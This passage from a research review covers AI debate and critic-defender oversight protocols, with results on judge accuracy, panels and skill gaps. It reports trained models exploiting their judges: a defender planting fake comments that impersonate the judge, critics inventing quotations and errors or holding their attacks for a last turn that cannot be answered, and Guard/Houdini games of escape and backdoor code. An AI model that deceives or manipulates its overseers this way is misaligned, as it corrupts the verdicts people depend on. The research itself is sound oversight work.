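The result changed when the researchers trained the judge on the squares that the assistants actually chose. On handwritten digits, when the judge could see which answers the assistants had named, its accuracy was 94.4% with a consultant and 94.1% with the best form of debate. No form of debate was clearly better than consultancy. The opponent had been compensating for the judge's weaknesses, and it added almost nothing once training had removed them.

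This fits Khan and colleagues' finding that persuasive consultants do more harm than persuasive debaters, and it suggests that the explanation has little to do with the long chains of argument in the theory. But the game is a limited model of oversight. It involves no arguments in words, and although a judge can often identify a picture from four random squares, a reviewer would learn almost nothing from four random lines of a long proof. Training the judge also required the correct labels. A judge without them will keep many of her weaknesses, so protecting her against those weaknesses could be the most useful thing an opponent does.

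### Judges who already have an opinion

Judges in the hidden-text experiments had never read the story and started with no view about it, but real judges often start with a view that may be wrong. *AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims* (Rahman and colleagues, 2025) tested how people's and models' prior beliefs affect debate. In October 2026, Carro and colleagues studied the same question with a larger range of arrangements, using 507 judgments by humans and more than 75,000 by models.

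The researchers chose ten scientific and technological developments that most people know little about and wrote ten pairs of specific claims about each, with one true and one false claim in every pair. One topic was supersonic passenger aircraft. Someone who thinks no such aircraft ever flew is likely to get related questions wrong, for example by believing American policy in the 1970s dealt only with exploratory research. The researchers balanced the groups so that about half the judges began with the right general belief and half with the wrong one.

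Each person first chose between two claims and said how confident she was. She then either read a debate between two copies of Claude Opus 4.5, in which each side had three turns of up to 100 words, or questioned a single assigned consultant. Finally, she chose again.

Accuracy rose significantly with debate, from 41.3% to 57.6% (p = 0.028), but barely changed with a consultant, going from 51.3% to 48.8%. A further group read a debate on one claim and then answered a question about another claim on the same topic. They were right 58.4% of the time, almost the same as the main debate group, but this was not significantly better than chance.

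The comparison with consultancy is weaker than it looks from these figures. The debate group started ten points lower, so it had more mistakes to correct. The percentages imply groups of about 92 and 80 people, small enough that the nine-point difference in final accuracy could easily be chance. The 57.6% has a margin of error of about ten points, so it is not clearly better than guessing. The study gives good evidence that debate corrected people's mistakes, but much weaker evidence that it works better than a consultant or reliably brings people to the truth.

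After a debate, people's confidence was still some indication of whether their verdicts were right. Of everyone who judged individually, 61% were right, compared with 74% of those who were at least 75% confident.

The results for the models were more confusing. Carro and colleagues tested the models in their normal state and after instructing them to hold a particular belief about the topic. The assigned belief was wrong half the time.

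| Judge | Normal state: before → after debate | Instructed belief: before → after debate |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 85.3% → 79.0% | 52.3% → 50.8% |
| GPT-5.2 | 84.9% → 90.4% | 51.5% → 52.5% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 92.9% → 96.0% | 52.5% → 53.8% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 91.8% → 91.3% | 50.3% → 60.1% |
| GPT-4o | 86.4% → 84.9% | 53.8% → 60.9% |

Only three of these ten changes are statistically significant: the gain for GPT-5.2 in its normal state, and the gains for Gemini 2.5 Pro and GPT-4o with instructed beliefs. Debate did not significantly help any of the three small open models. One of them, Gemma 3 4B, fell from 72.3% to 47.5%, about the level of guessing.

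Without the instructed beliefs, the larger models could already answer most of the questions correctly, so debate could add little. The instructed beliefs left more room for improvement but made the results harder to interpret. The instructions told the model both to answer from the assigned point of view and to change its answer if given strong enough reasons. A model that keeps its answer may be following the first instruction rather than failing to understand the debate.

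In the results for Claude Sonnet 4, the effect of each arrangement depended on whether the judge's prior belief was right. After a debate, accuracy rose slightly from 91% to 93% among judges who started with the right belief and fell from 13% to 8% among those who started with the wrong one. After a session with a consultant, accuracy fell from 92% to 75% among judges who started out right and rose from 11% to 21% among those who started out wrong. One explanation is that a debate always includes someone arguing for what the judge already believes, so a judge looking for confirmation will find some, whereas nobody answers a consultant who disagrees with her. If this is right, an opponent makes the judge harder to mislead and also harder to correct.

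The human judges did not follow this pattern, since debate corrected many more of their beliefs than it overturned. Rahman and colleagues had obtained better results with models too. Carro and colleagues report that models given human-like personas in that study were more accurate than both people and models without personas. Their own models that were instructed to hold certain beliefs ended close to human accuracy. Carro and colleagues suggest that the two methods may differ in how strongly an induced belief overrides the model's existing knowledge.

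### Panels of judges

A panel might cancel out the mistakes of individual judges, so Carro and colleagues grouped the judges' verdicts and took a majority vote. The accuracy of human panels rose from 43.1% before the debate to 62.5% after it. When votes were weighted by each judge's confidence, accuracy rose from 45.8% to 65.3%, the highest final accuracy human judges reached under any arrangement.

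These gains of almost 20 points come partly from majority voting itself. If three people vote independently and each is right with probability *p*, the majority is right with probability *p*²(3 − 2*p*). This is 64.8% when *p* is 60%, but only 42.5% when *p* is 45%. Voting therefore lowered the panels' accuracy before the debate, when most people were wrong, and raised it afterwards. The panels' improvement over a single judge after a debate was much smaller, from 61.3% to between 62.5% and 65.3%.

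Discussion did not clearly improve accuracy. Small groups of people talked for three to ten minutes after reading a debate, and their accuracy went from 63.0% to 62.2%. Among people who discussed the question with two language models, accuracy went from 54.3% to 57.1%, a difference that could be chance.

Among the models, panels of Claude Sonnet 4 copies did slightly worse when they had to agree on an answer, with accuracy falling from 49.0% to 44.0%. Most of the drop occurred in panels where the majority had started with the right belief. When the panel had to reach a consensus, 54% of judges in the minority changed their answer, compared with 5% of those in the majority. When no consensus was required, minority judges who were right gave in more often (26%) than those who were wrong (18%).

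In mixed panels of seven judges drawn from five different models, discussion raised accuracy from 58.3% to 64.3%, but it slightly lowered accuracy in panels of seven copies of one model. In mixed panels, minority judges who were wrong also became more likely to change their minds than those who were right. The mixed judges had different demographic personas as well as different models, so the experiment does not show which kind of variety helped. Increasing a panel from three to seven judges made no significant difference to its final accuracy.

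Identical judges on a panel share the same weaknesses, so an assistant that has learned to exploit one can exploit them all. Carro and colleagues could not test this directly because their debaters argued for fixed claims and had not trained against the judges.

### Why the results differ

Much of the disagreement between these studies comes from differences in what the judges don't know. Debate helps most when the assistants have evidence that the judge needs and can recognise. In QuALITY, the judge starts at close to 50% accuracy, and a single genuine quotation may settle the question. A model that already knows 85% or 90% of the answers has little to gain from debate, and a good argument for the wrong side can still persuade it to give up a correct answer. Carro and colleagues give the same explanation for the difference between their model judges and those of Khan and colleagues.

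The results also depend on the baseline. Debate has usually beaten a consultant assigned an answer to defend. Its advantage shrinks when the judge hears a consultant for each side, and it can vanish or reverse when a single consultant chooses its own answer. Studies that report "debate against consultancy" therefore often measure different things.

Differences between the human judges probably also matter, though nobody has isolated their effect. Khan and colleagues trained 30 people, kept the best 21 and gave them weeks of practice, after which they reached 88% accuracy. Carro and colleagues recruited people online, and each judged one debate. Their debaters also had no source text to quote, so the judges mostly read unsupported claims from two debaters, each arguing for one answer regardless of the truth. Economic theory predicts that a judge who cannot check any of these claims will learn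 nothing. The judges still gained something from the debates, which suggests that they could test some of the arguments against each other or against what they already knew.

It is unclear why people gained from those debates when most models did not. Kenton and colleagues suspect that judging a debate is unfamiliar to models because developers mostly train them to answer questions directly, and they propose training models as judges to test this. Alternatively, debate may work best when the capability gap between the assistants and the judge is moderate. This fits several of the model judges in both studies but not the people, whose gap with Claude Opus 4.5 was presumably the largest, unless the ability to follow an argument matters more than general capability.

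The role of refutation is also unresolved. Irving and colleagues argued for debate on the grounds that an opponent can expose a lie, but extra rounds of reply rarely helped in these experiments, and a strong judge sometimes ignored a correct rebuttal. The debaters may have been too weak to refute each other well, the questions may not have required refutation, or the judges may not have known how to use it. Each explanation would call for a different remedy, and the existing experiments do not distinguish between them.

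## One assistant answers and another criticises

Unlike the debaters in most of those experiments, a defender chooses its own answer. The critic only has to show that this answer is wrong and doesn't need to know the right one. In the reviewer's proof, for example, the critic could point to a lemma that fails for the empty set without knowing how to repair it.

This arrangement suits questions with no short list of possible answers. If two assistants each write a program for the same task, their programs may be nearly the same and give them little to argue about, whereas a critic always has something to examine. The arrangement also removes one source of dishonesty, because the defender never has to argue for an answer it believes is wrong. But when the defender's answer is right, a critic that may only attack has no honest case to make.

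### Critics that help people find flaws

The first model-written critiques were meant to help people. In *Self-critiquing models for assisting human evaluators*, Saunders, Yeh and colleagues (2022) trained language models at OpenAI to imitate human-written criticisms of short summaries. When asked to list all the flaws they could find in a summary, people who saw up to eight suggestions from the model listed about 50% more flaws than those who worked alone.

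The model had to produce a criticism every time, even of a perfect summary, so people might have been accepting invented flaws. To test this, Saunders and colleagues included summaries whose writers had deliberately hidden a flaw in them. People found the hidden flaw 27% of the time without the model's criticisms and 45% of the time with them. The writers also checked the other criticisms people listed, and considered 71% valid with the model's help and 73% without it. The model's suggestions therefore don't seem to have made people much more gullible. But people listed more criticisms in total when they had help, so they also listed more invalid ones.

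Saunders and colleagues found signs of another limit. Their models could often recognise a poor summary without being able to explain what was wrong with it, which would leave a judge with nothing to check. This gap did not clearly shrink in larger models.

Two years later, also at OpenAI, McAleese, Pokorny and colleagues trained a model to criticise computer programs (*LLM Critics Help Catch LLM Bugs*, 2024). Contractors added subtle bugs to programs that ChatGPT had written, described each bug and rated critiques of the altered program. The researchers then used reinforcement learning to train the critic, a version of GPT-4, to write critiques that would earn high ratings. It caught far more of the added bugs than human contractors, even though the contractors had a median of five years' experience with the programming language and spent about 50 minutes on each program.

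The critic also reported bugs that did not exist. Critics that invented more bugs tended to catch more real ones too, since a longer list of complaints is more likely to include a real problem. McAleese and colleagues could adjust this trade-off by generating 28 candidate critiques and favouring longer or shorter ones, but they did not know which setting would be best for training other models. People working with the critic caught about as many bugs as the critic alone and reported fewer false ones.

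The added bugs were essential to the training. When the researchers left them out, raters agreed with one another less often and the resulting critics were much worse. The researchers also tested the critic on real ChatGPT answers that a first contractor had called flawless. When the critic claimed to find a problem, a second contractor who read its critique rated the answer substantially lower in 24% of cases. Without critiques, second contractors did so for only 6% of the supposedly flawless answers. This comparison is biased in the critic's favour because the 24% covers only the answers it had picked out. Such cases are also hard to judge because nobody knew for certain which of the reported problems were real.

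### What a critic's objections are worth

Suppose the defender's answers are wrong 20% of the time, the critic finds the flaw in 70% of the wrong ones, and the judge accepts 80% of sound objections. She approves an answer unless an objection convinces her. The critic and the judge therefore catch 0.7 × 0.8 = 56% of the wrong answers. The judge approves the other 44%, which make up 8.8% of all answers.

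False objections have a cost as well. If they persuade her to reject 10% of the right answers, she loses a right answer in 8% of all cases. For 1,000 answers, the results are:

| | Judge accepts | Judge rejects |
|---|---|---|
| 800 right answers | 720 | 80 |
| 200 wrong answers | 88 | 112 |

Without the critic, she would make 200 mistakes by accepting every answer. With the critic she makes 168, a modest improvement, but she accepts fewer than half as many wrong answers. The critic leads her to reject 112 wrong answers and 80 right ones, so it is worth having as long as accepting a wrong answer does at least 0.71 times as much harm as rejecting a right one (80 divided by 112). The critic is clearly worth having for the reviewer, who would rather send back a sound proof than let a false theorem into circulation.

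The judge would make fewer mistakes with a good trusted assistant. Suppose it assesses 90% of right answers and 90% of wrong answers correctly, and she adopts its verdicts. She then rejects 80 right answers, as before, but accepts only 20 wrong ones. An assistant that was correct 83.2% of the time would make as many mistakes in total as the critic and the judge together. The critic does worse partly because the judge rejects one sound objection in five, whereas she accepts every verdict from the trusted assistant.

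That belief may be mistaken. If the trusted assistant secretly approves everything, she accepts all 200 wrong answers. If the probability of this is *p*, the expected number of wrong answers she accepts is 20 + 180*p*, which exceeds the critic's 88 once *p* is above about 38%. On these figures, the critic is the better choice only if she seriously doubts the assistant's honesty. But the average doesn't reflect the risk that the assistant fails on all the proofs at once.

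So far the example has treated the critic's behaviour as fixed, but training changes it. If the critic's reward is 1 minus the defender's, the critic gets almost nothing for conceding that an answer is right, while an invented objection brings it 0.1 on average. A critic rewarded only for winning will therefore learn to object to every answer. The judge then learns nothing from the presence of an objection and has to assess the objection's content.

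A critic that is free to agree can give the judge more information than one that must always object. If 20% of answers are wrong, and the critic objects to 70% of the wrong ones and 10% of the right ones, its objection raises the probability that an answer is wrong to 64%, and its agreement lowers it to about 8%. The judge can use this even if she understands none of the critic's reasons. This works only while the critic has no motive to misreport. Allowing it to agree doesn't guarantee that, because its reward must also make honest agreement worthwhile. Without an answer key, that reward has to come from the judge.

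### Critics that nobody has trained to win

In experiments by Elasky and colleagues, the critics had this freedom but had not been trained in a way that rewarded abusing it. The experiments used 976 programming problems and 120 puzzles from ARC-AGI-2, in which the solver has to infer a rule from examples and apply it to a new grid. The judge could see the problem and the answer. In each of five pairings, a more capable model played both the defender and the critic, and a less capable one judged.

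Elasky and colleagues compared this setup with open consultancy, which has no critic. Because judges tend to agree with a lone defender, they measured the verdicts by macro-F1, the average of one score for identifying right answers and one for identifying wrong answers. Each score is the harmonic mean of precision (the share of the judge's verdicts of that kind that are correct) and recall (the share of answers of that kind that the judge identifies). If 60% of the answers are right and the judge approves all of them, its accuracy is 60% but its macro-F1 is 37.5%, because its score for wrong answers is zero.

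The last two columns below give the share of correct verdicts in which the judge worked something out for itself rather than summarising what it had read.

| Defender and critic | Judge | Task | Change in macro-F1 with a critic | Judge checked, no critic | Judge checked, critic present |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-122B | Qwen3.5-35B | Programs | +14.0 points | 99% | 98% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | Gemini 3 Flash | Puzzles | +14.0 points | 88% | 91% |
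| Claude Opus 4.6 | Claude Opus 4.5 | Puzzles | +15.7 points | 100% | 100% |
| gpt-oss-120B | gpt-oss-20B | Programs | +1.4 points | 82% | 31% |
| Qwen3.5-35B | Qwen3-4B | Programs | −0.2 points | 67% | 53% |

The first three gains are statistically significant and the last two changes are not. A simpler wording of the judge's instructions cut the first gain to 7.3 points. In the three successful pairings, the judges approved fewer wrong answers and rejected about as many right ones as before. Plain accuracy also rose by roughly 8 to 11 points, so the choice of measure does not explain the result.

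Elasky and colleagues suggest that a critic helps if it is better than the judge at telling right answers from wrong ones and the judge checks what it says. In the two unsuccessful pairings, the critic could tell right answers from wrong ones no better than the judge could when reading the answer alone, and the judge checked less once a critic was present. Because both conditions failed in the same two pairings, the experiment cannot show which matters more. The researchers treat this explanation as a hypothesis because they tested only five pairings.

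The results give some reason to doubt the second condition. In the successful pairings, the judge's score ended within three points of the critic's own. A judge that really tested each objection should correct some of the critic's mistakes and sometimes score higher than the critic. On the programming problems, the judges did much worse when the critic was wrong, although those questions were probably also harder. The judges may have largely adopted the critic's opinion, despite the working they showed. That would be sensible if the critic is more capable and has no reason to mislead, but it would make the critic, in effect, a trusted assistant.

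Argument beyond the first critique added no measurable benefit. In the successful pairings, a judge who saw only the answer and one critique gave the same verdict as after a full exchange in 94% to 99% of cases. Replacing the critic with a second consultant did not close the gap on the programming problems, so the critic's benefit did not come only from extra computing power. One independent critique may be enough for judging a single answer. Rebuttals could still be useful in training, which this experiment did not include.

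### Training the critic and the defender together

Training gives both assistants an incentive to exploit the judge. In a report from August 2026, Kenton and colleagues at Google DeepMind allowed this exploitation and compared three protocols. In A, the judge votes on the defender's solution alone. In AB, the critic adds a critique before the vote. In ABA, the defender also replies.

The rewards were the vote shares described earlier, *r* for the defender and 1 − *r* for the critic. In AB and ABA, one model of the Gemini 2.5 Flash class learned to play both roles. The judge was the smaller Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite, which did not change during training. The problems resembled those in the American Invitational Mathematics Examination, a contest for strong school students. The researchers knew the correct answers but used them only to measure results, except in one comparison run.

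They tracked the judge with the Matthews correlation coefficient, which is 1 when the verdicts match the truth perfectly and 0 when they are unrelated to it. If *a* is the number of right answers accepted, *b* of wrong answers rejected, *c* of wrong answers accepted and *d* of right answers rejected, the coefficient is

(*ab* − *cd*) / √((*a* + *c*)(*a* + *d*)(*b* + *c*)(*b* + *d*)).

This measure is about 0.47 for the 1,000 answers in the worked example. Unlike accuracy, it shows when a judge scores well only because most answers are right.

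In protocol A, the defender's reward kept rising while the accuracy of its solutions peaked and then fell. The defender had learned to write comments into its solutions as though they came from the judge or a critic. After 30% of training, about 90% of its solutions contained these fake comments, and by 60% of training almost all did. The judge's explanations shrank from 3,000 words to 500, and the judge began to repeat the defender's steps instead of testing them.

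With a critic, the impersonation did not develop and the judge's coefficient stayed stable for much longer. Accuracy stayed near its peak. These are the highest accuracies on problems the model had not trained on:

| Source of the reward | Peak accuracy |
|---|---|
| Judge alone (A) | 72.6% |
| Judge with a critic (AB) | 74.7% |
| The correct answers | 77.3% |

Adding the critic closed about 45% of the accuracy gap between training on the judge's verdicts and training on the correct answers, but this was a gain of only two points, based on four runs with a critic and three without. Kenton and colleagues calculate a 99.87% probability that training with the critic reaches the higher peak, but acknowledge that this is too high because the calculation treats several attempts at the same problem as independent. They consider the stability of accuracy more important than the higher peak, because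 developers without an answer key cannot tell when accuracy has peaked and training should stop.

Slower learning could account for some of this stability. To keep two-player training steady, the researchers cut the learning rate by three quarters and used only half of each batch to train the defender's solutions. A defender that learns more slowly takes longer to discover how to exploit the judge. The higher peak suggests that the critic did more than delay the problem, but a lone defender trained equally slowly would be a fairer comparison for the later decline.

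Just changing what the judge saw did not work. The defender learned to exploit the judge faster than in A when the judge had to choose the better of two solutions. When the defender had to write in short numbered steps, accuracy peaked lower and then fell sharply.

### Weaker judges and dishonest instructions

Kenton and colleagues then weakened the judge by removing its private reasoning and limiting its response to fewer than 50 words, so that it could rarely solve the problems itself. Both the judge's reliability and the accuracy of the solutions held up best in ABA, which includes the defender's reply, less well in AB and worst in A. Solutions trained in ABA under the weakened judge were nearly as accurate as those trained in AB under the normal judge. The reply had brought no benefit with the normal judge, which fits Elasky and colleagues' finding that a capable judge gains little from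 rebuttals.

The critic invented quotations and accused the defender of misreading the problem, and the weakened judge often believed it. The defender replied with capital letters and accusations of its own. The longer exchange still produced better verdicts. The reply may have given the judge more mathematics to examine, since the judge's short responses focused more on mathematical detail in ABA, but the researchers did not establish the cause.

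In another test, the defender was instructed to give a wrong final answer, and in one version the critic was also instructed to persuade the judge to reach the wrong verdict. At first the defender obeyed, sometimes so clumsily that it told the judge it was supposed to be wrong. With training, it soon stopped following the instruction, and its solutions became about as accurate as those of a defender with normal instructions. This happened with or without a critic, but with one, the defender's peak accuracy was higher and the judge stayed more reliable.

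It is encouraging that rewarding a model for convincing the judge can steer it away from wrong answers, but this was an easy case. The model was dishonest only because a sentence in its instructions told it to be, and solving the problem was the simplest way to win. The same reward also made the critic less honest when it overrode the critic's usual instruction to confirm correct solutions. Under the weakened judge, the dishonest critic kept inventing arithmetic errors because the judge believed it, so training did not correct it.

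Two further experiments suggest that the judge limited how well the critic learned. When the researchers rewarded the critic for classifying solutions correctly according to the answer key, it learned to do so reasonably well. When they rewarded it for leading the judge to the correct verdict, it improved only slowly. They suspect that the judge's votes were too noisy or that the judge changed its verdict too rarely. A critic can therefore identify a wrong solution and say so, yet fail to get the judge to reject it.

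### When the critic exploits the judge

The critic behaved this well only because Kenton and colleagues limited the length of its critiques. In early runs without a limit, the critiques grew much longer and the critic won on almost all problems, since the judge tended to favour the side that wrote more. Limits of 50, 100 or 150 words, with a penalty for exceeding them, restored the balance. Even at 150 words, the critic used bold type and emphatic language and sometimes dominated the game, but the solutions did not become less accurate.

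The researchers think players trained this way will probably learn to exploit the judge unless developers restrict them. But the researchers' word limit also makes some valid criticisms hard to express. A critic may be able to identify a wrong sum in 100 words, but it could hardly explain why a lemma in category theory fails. Developers also need to know in advance which weakness the critic will exploit, because a limit that stops it from winning by writing a lot won't stop it from winning with a short lie.

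Another group trained a defender and a critic on competition mathematics at about the same time, with less reassuring results. A Qwen model with 30 billion parameters played both roles, and in one set of runs a weaker judge, Llama 3.1 8B, decided who won. The critic always spoke last and could write up to 768 tokens, or several hundred words, per turn. It learned to condemn every solution in harsh and emotive language. In the longer version, the critic learned to agree at first that the solution seemed correct, then attack it in the final turn, when the defender could no longer answer.

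The judge increasingly rejected correct solutions, yet the defender's solutions kept getting more accurate. With the weaker judge, they also became more accurate than those of a defender trained without a critic. This is possible because a reward can be wrong about most answers and still favour the right ones. If the critic in the worked example became so good at deceiving the judge that she accepted only 30% of right answers and 10% of wrong ones, her verdict would be wrong in 58% of cases. But a right answer would still earn 0.3 on average and a wrong one 0.1. The training algorithm compares attempts at the same problem, so it would continue to reinforce the right ones.

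Someone who only wants a better defender might accept this, but the reviewer could not, because she also wants to know whether to believe this particular proof, and by then the verdicts would be nearly useless for that. It is also risky to teach spurious attacks to the model that will later write the proofs.

Kenton and colleagues attribute part of the difference to the problems, most of which the Qwen model could already solve before training. When solutions are mostly right, a critic has few real mistakes to find, so if it is rewarded only for winning, it has to learn to win without relying on real mistakes. The Qwen runs also allowed much longer critiques, and Kenton and colleagues' early runs suggest that this is enough to cause trouble. The two groups used different models, judges and turn orders too, and the Qwen results come from a single run of each version, so nobody can yet say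 how much each difference contributed. It might help to penalise objections that the defender shows to be spurious, or to have both sides make their final statements simultaneously.

### Whether the critic has to be trained at all

If training corrupts the critic, developers could leave it untrained and train only the defender. A study from 2026 by Arcadia Alignment, a group that does research on debate, suggests that this might work. The researchers did not train any models. They imitated the effect of training by generating many versions of each statement and keeping the ones that did best with the judge:

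1. For each question, Claude Sonnet 4.6 wrote 50 solutions, with 50 critiques of each one.
2. A weaker model, Qwen3.6-35B, gave the probability that the solution was right after reading each critique.
3. To imitate a trained critic, the researchers favoured the critiques that lowered this probability most.
4. To imitate a trained defender, they favoured the solutions that did best against those critiques.

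In some versions the defender could also reply, with 20 possible replies to each critique. A single question then took about 52,500 statements and cost around $500, so the study covered only 28 questions. The questions came from programming, the ARC-AGI-1 puzzles and proofs written in Lean, a language that lets software check every step.

Without a critic, selecting more strongly for solutions that convinced the judge made the chosen programs less accurate. Adding a critic removed this decline. On the puzzles, the same selection without a critic raised accuracy by 20 points, so stronger selection did not always lead to exploiting the judge. Letting the defender reply helped further on programs and puzzles but hurt on the Lean proofs. On those proofs, giving the defender more time to think also helped more than adding a critic.

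Selecting the strongest critiques made almost no difference in any of the three areas. Arcadia Alignment considers this inconclusive because its estimates become noisier as selection gets stronger, and the questions may have been too easy for a better critic to matter. A follow-up analysis adds another reason for caution, because the score with an "untrained" critic was an average over many critiques, and the averaging accounted for much of the benefit. The experiment therefore compares choosing the most damaging critique with averaging over dozens of ordinary ones, which is a much higher standard than a single ordinary critique.

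The results also varied by question. On five of the ten programming questions, stronger critiques did help, usually because they contained a counterexample that weaker ones had missed. In one of these questions, a random walk starts at the centre of a tree with *N* arms of length *M*, and the program has to calculate the average number of steps needed to visit every point. The defender had guessed the formula *NM*(*NM* + *N* − 1), which gives 6 steps for two arms of length 1. In one critique, the critic also calculated 6 and concluded that the formula happened to work in that case, and the judge gave the program a 59% chance of being right. In a stronger critique, the critic claimed that the correct number was 4, and the judge's estimate fell to zero.

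The correct number is 5. The first step always reaches the end of one arm. From there, each trip back to the centre and out again takes two steps and has an even chance of reaching the other end, so the rest of the walk takes four steps on average. The critic was right that the formula fails, but its counterexample contained an error. The judge, which had to answer with a single word, accepted the objection anyway. Its verdict would count as correct in any of these experiments, but a judge that believes a miscalculated objection to a wrong program could just as easily believe one to a correct program.

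However, Kenton and colleagues conclude from preliminary training runs that the critic has to learn alongside the defender. When they kept the critic fixed while the defender trained, the results were no better than with no critic, or were worse. These runs deserve less weight than their main experiments because the paper gives no detailed results for them.

| | Kenton and colleagues | Qwen experiment | Arcadia Alignment |
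|---|---|---|---|
| How the players improved | Training in both roles | Training in both roles | Selection among ready-made statements |
| Questions | Difficult mathematics | Mathematics that the model could mostly solve | Programs, puzzles and Lean proofs |
| Limit on the critic | 50 to 150 words | 768 tokens per turn | One to three paragraphs, never conceding |
| Effect of a critic that learns or is selected to win | Judge stays reliable for longer | Judge rejects more and more right answers | Little measurable change |

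The different methods could explain why a fixed critic was enough in one study and failed in the other. Selection picks the best existing statement for each question separately. Training carries what works on one question over to the next, so a defender can find a trick that gets past a fixed critic and use it on every problem, as the lone defender did when it impersonated the judge. Kenton and colleagues found that the ability to convince the judge carried over to new problems more easily than mathematical skill did, perhaps because a judge has the same weaknesses on every problem, while each problem needs different mathematics. Arcadia Alignment warns that its method cannot detect such general tricks.

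A fixed critic may therefore be good enough for choosing among a few answers but not for long training. To test this, researchers would have to train one defender against a fixed critic and another against a critic that learns, keeping the judge, problems and learning rate the same. They would also have to continue training long after accuracy peaks.

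## When one assistant is stronger than the other

A critic that stays fixed while the defender trains will eventually become the weaker side. Two debaters can also be unequal if one argues better or has more computing power. Even when the debaters are equals, the true answer may be harder to explain than the false one. Correcting unequal skill does not make the true answer easier to explain, so it helps to treat these problems separately.

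### How far skill can outweigh the truth

Researchers often measure debating skill with Elo ratings, a system from chess. If two players have ratings *E*₁ and *E*₂, the first player's chance of winning is

*p* = 1 / (1 + 10^((*E*₂ − *E*₁)/400)).

A player's chance of winning depends only on the difference between the two ratings. A player with a 200-point lead wins about 76% of contests, and one with a 400-point lead wins about 91%.

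Suppose defending the truth is worth 200 points to either debater. Two equally skilled debaters then lead the reviewer to the right verdict 76% of the time. If the debater on the wrong side is 200 points more skilled, its extra skill cancels the advantage of truth, and the reviewer is right 50% of the time. If it is 400 points more skilled, she is right 24% of the time.

| Lead of the stronger debater | Judge is right when it defends the truth | Judge is right when it defends the falsehood | Average if chance assigns the sides |
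|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 76% | 76% | 76% |
| 200 | 91% | 50% | 70% |
| 400 | 97% | 24% | 60% |
| 600 | 99% | 9% | 54% |

A reviewer can allow for the gap only if she knows which debater is stronger. With a 400-point gap, the stronger debater wins most debates but is right in only 56% of those it wins. When the weaker debater wins, it is right 89% of the time. The reviewer should therefore demand more from the stronger side, much as the judge in Shin's model puts the burden of proof on the better-informed party. But the weaker debater wins only about one debate in seven, so the more reliable result is uncommon.

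A gap in strength also weakens the incentive to be honest in training. Against an equal opponent, a debater in this example wins 76% of the time with the truth and 24% with a falsehood, a difference of 52 percentage points. With a 400-point rating lead, it wins 97% of the time with the truth and 76% with a falsehood, so the difference falls to 21 percentage points. With a 600-point lead, it falls to 8.

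### Stronger advocates before AI judges

More skilled advocates win more often before AI judges. *Assessing and Explaining the Persuadability of Large Language Models* (Suttle and Lillis, 2026) used 15 appeals from the United States, England and Wales, and Ireland in which the real judges had disagreed. Four language models of differing persuasiveness wrote arguments for both sides of every case. Twenty AI judges, some of them the same model allowed different amounts of reasoning, then read the facts and one argument for each side and named a winner. Advocates were assigned to sides at random, so each would have won about half its cases if the quality of advocacy made no difference.

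Averaged over all pairs of advocates, the stronger one won between 58% and 71% of the time, depending on the judge. The strongest advocate beat the weakest between 63% and just over 90% of the time. By the Elo formula, that is a lead of about 90 points with one judge and nearly 400 with another, so the size of a skill gap depends on the judge as well as the advocates.

An assistant's skill may barely sway a judge because the judge reasons well for itself, or because it cannot tell a strong argument from a weak one. The 63% came from GPT-5-nano, a small model run at its minimum reasoning setting. Further tests by Suttle and Lillis suggested that at least some of their judges could not tell strong arguments from weak ones.

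In one version of the experiment, the advocates also received a summary of the arguments from the real case. The stronger advocates kept about the same advantage before most judges, so missing a good argument does not fully explain why the weaker ones lost.

The experiment shows that an advocate's skill affects verdicts, but it can't show how often skill leads the judge to the wrong verdict, because these cases had no agreed right answer. The advocates also wrote their arguments without seeing each other's, so it doesn't show whether a chance to reply would have helped the weaker side.

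### A gap between the judge and the debaters

The best-known figures on capability gaps in oversight are for the gap between an overseer and the system it oversees, rather than between two assistants. They come from *Scaling Laws For Scalable Oversight* (Engels, Baek and colleagues, 2025), which treats oversight as a game between a "Guard", which oversees, and a "Houdini", which tries to get past it. Language models played four such games.

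| Game | Guard | Houdini | Estimated success of oversight |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mafia | Five villagers trying to identify a hidden enemy | The hidden enemy | 13.5% |
| Debate | The judge | Both debaters | 51.7% |
| Backdoor Code | A reviewer checking a program for a hidden flaw | The model that inserted the flaw | 10.0% |
| Wargames | A monitor at a fictional AI company | An AI system trying to escape | 9.4% |

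The estimates are for a Houdini whose general ability is 400 Elo points above the Guard's, based on ratings from Chatbot Arena, where people vote on which of two answers is better. Engels and colleagues fitted lines to the results of up to 14 models and used them to calculate the success rates. They also allowed for oversight in several steps, in which a trusted model oversees a somewhat stronger one, which then oversees a still stronger one. Every step has to succeed, and the table uses the number of steps that gives the best chance of success.

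The 51.7% success rate in Debate is barely better than guessing, since a judge who picks a side at random is right half the time. Success rates in the other games are far lower, but a random player almost never wins those games.

The same model played both debaters, so these figures can only suggest what happens when equal debaters improve together, not what happens when one is stronger. On three of the four sets of questions, more capable judges did better, while the debaters' ability made little difference to the judge's success. Engels and colleagues had expected this because the debaters work against each other. By contrast, Khan and colleagues had found that judges became more accurate as both debaters became more persuasive. Engels and colleagues used only 20 questions from each set, too few to detect a small effect of that kind.

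### Arguing against one's own opinion

A model may argue better for an answer it already accepts, in which case even two copies of the same model will be unequal in a debate. Carro, Mester and colleagues (2025) tested this in *AI Debaters are More Persuasive*, a year before their study of judges' prior beliefs. They began with 300 questions, mostly moral dilemmas, and counted an answer as a model's belief if the model kept giving it when they repeated and reworded the question. They kept the 145 questions on which all four of their models were consistent. Each model argued both sides against every other model, with the weaker Claude 3.5 Haiku as judge.

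OpenAI's o3 had an Elo rating 199 points above that of Gemini 2.0 Flash. The Elo formula predicts that o3 would win 76% of their debates with that lead, and it won 80%. All four models had higher ratings when they defended their own beliefs than when they argued against them.

Carro and colleagues see this as support for the idea that lying is harder than refuting a lie. But the questions had no agreed right answers, so the experiment could not show that truth has an advantage. If models debate better when they defend what they believe, that helps the judge only when their beliefs are right. Suppose two copies of one model debate, defending its belief is worth 100 points to a debater, and nothing else favours the truth. The side that both copies believe wins 64% of the time. If the model is right about 90% of the questions, the judge reaches the right verdict 61% of the time. On the other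 10%, where she most needs the debate to correct the model, she is right only 36% of the time.

The debaters' beliefs may also not have caused the advantage. In repeated debates on the same question, the judge chose the same position about 85% of the time, whoever defended it. Carro and colleagues think the judge's prior opinions played a substantial part. Some questions, such as whether a student should search the internet for answers during an exam, had answers that most people would find obvious. If the judge already shared the debaters' view, they would win more often when defending it, even if they argued both sides equally well.

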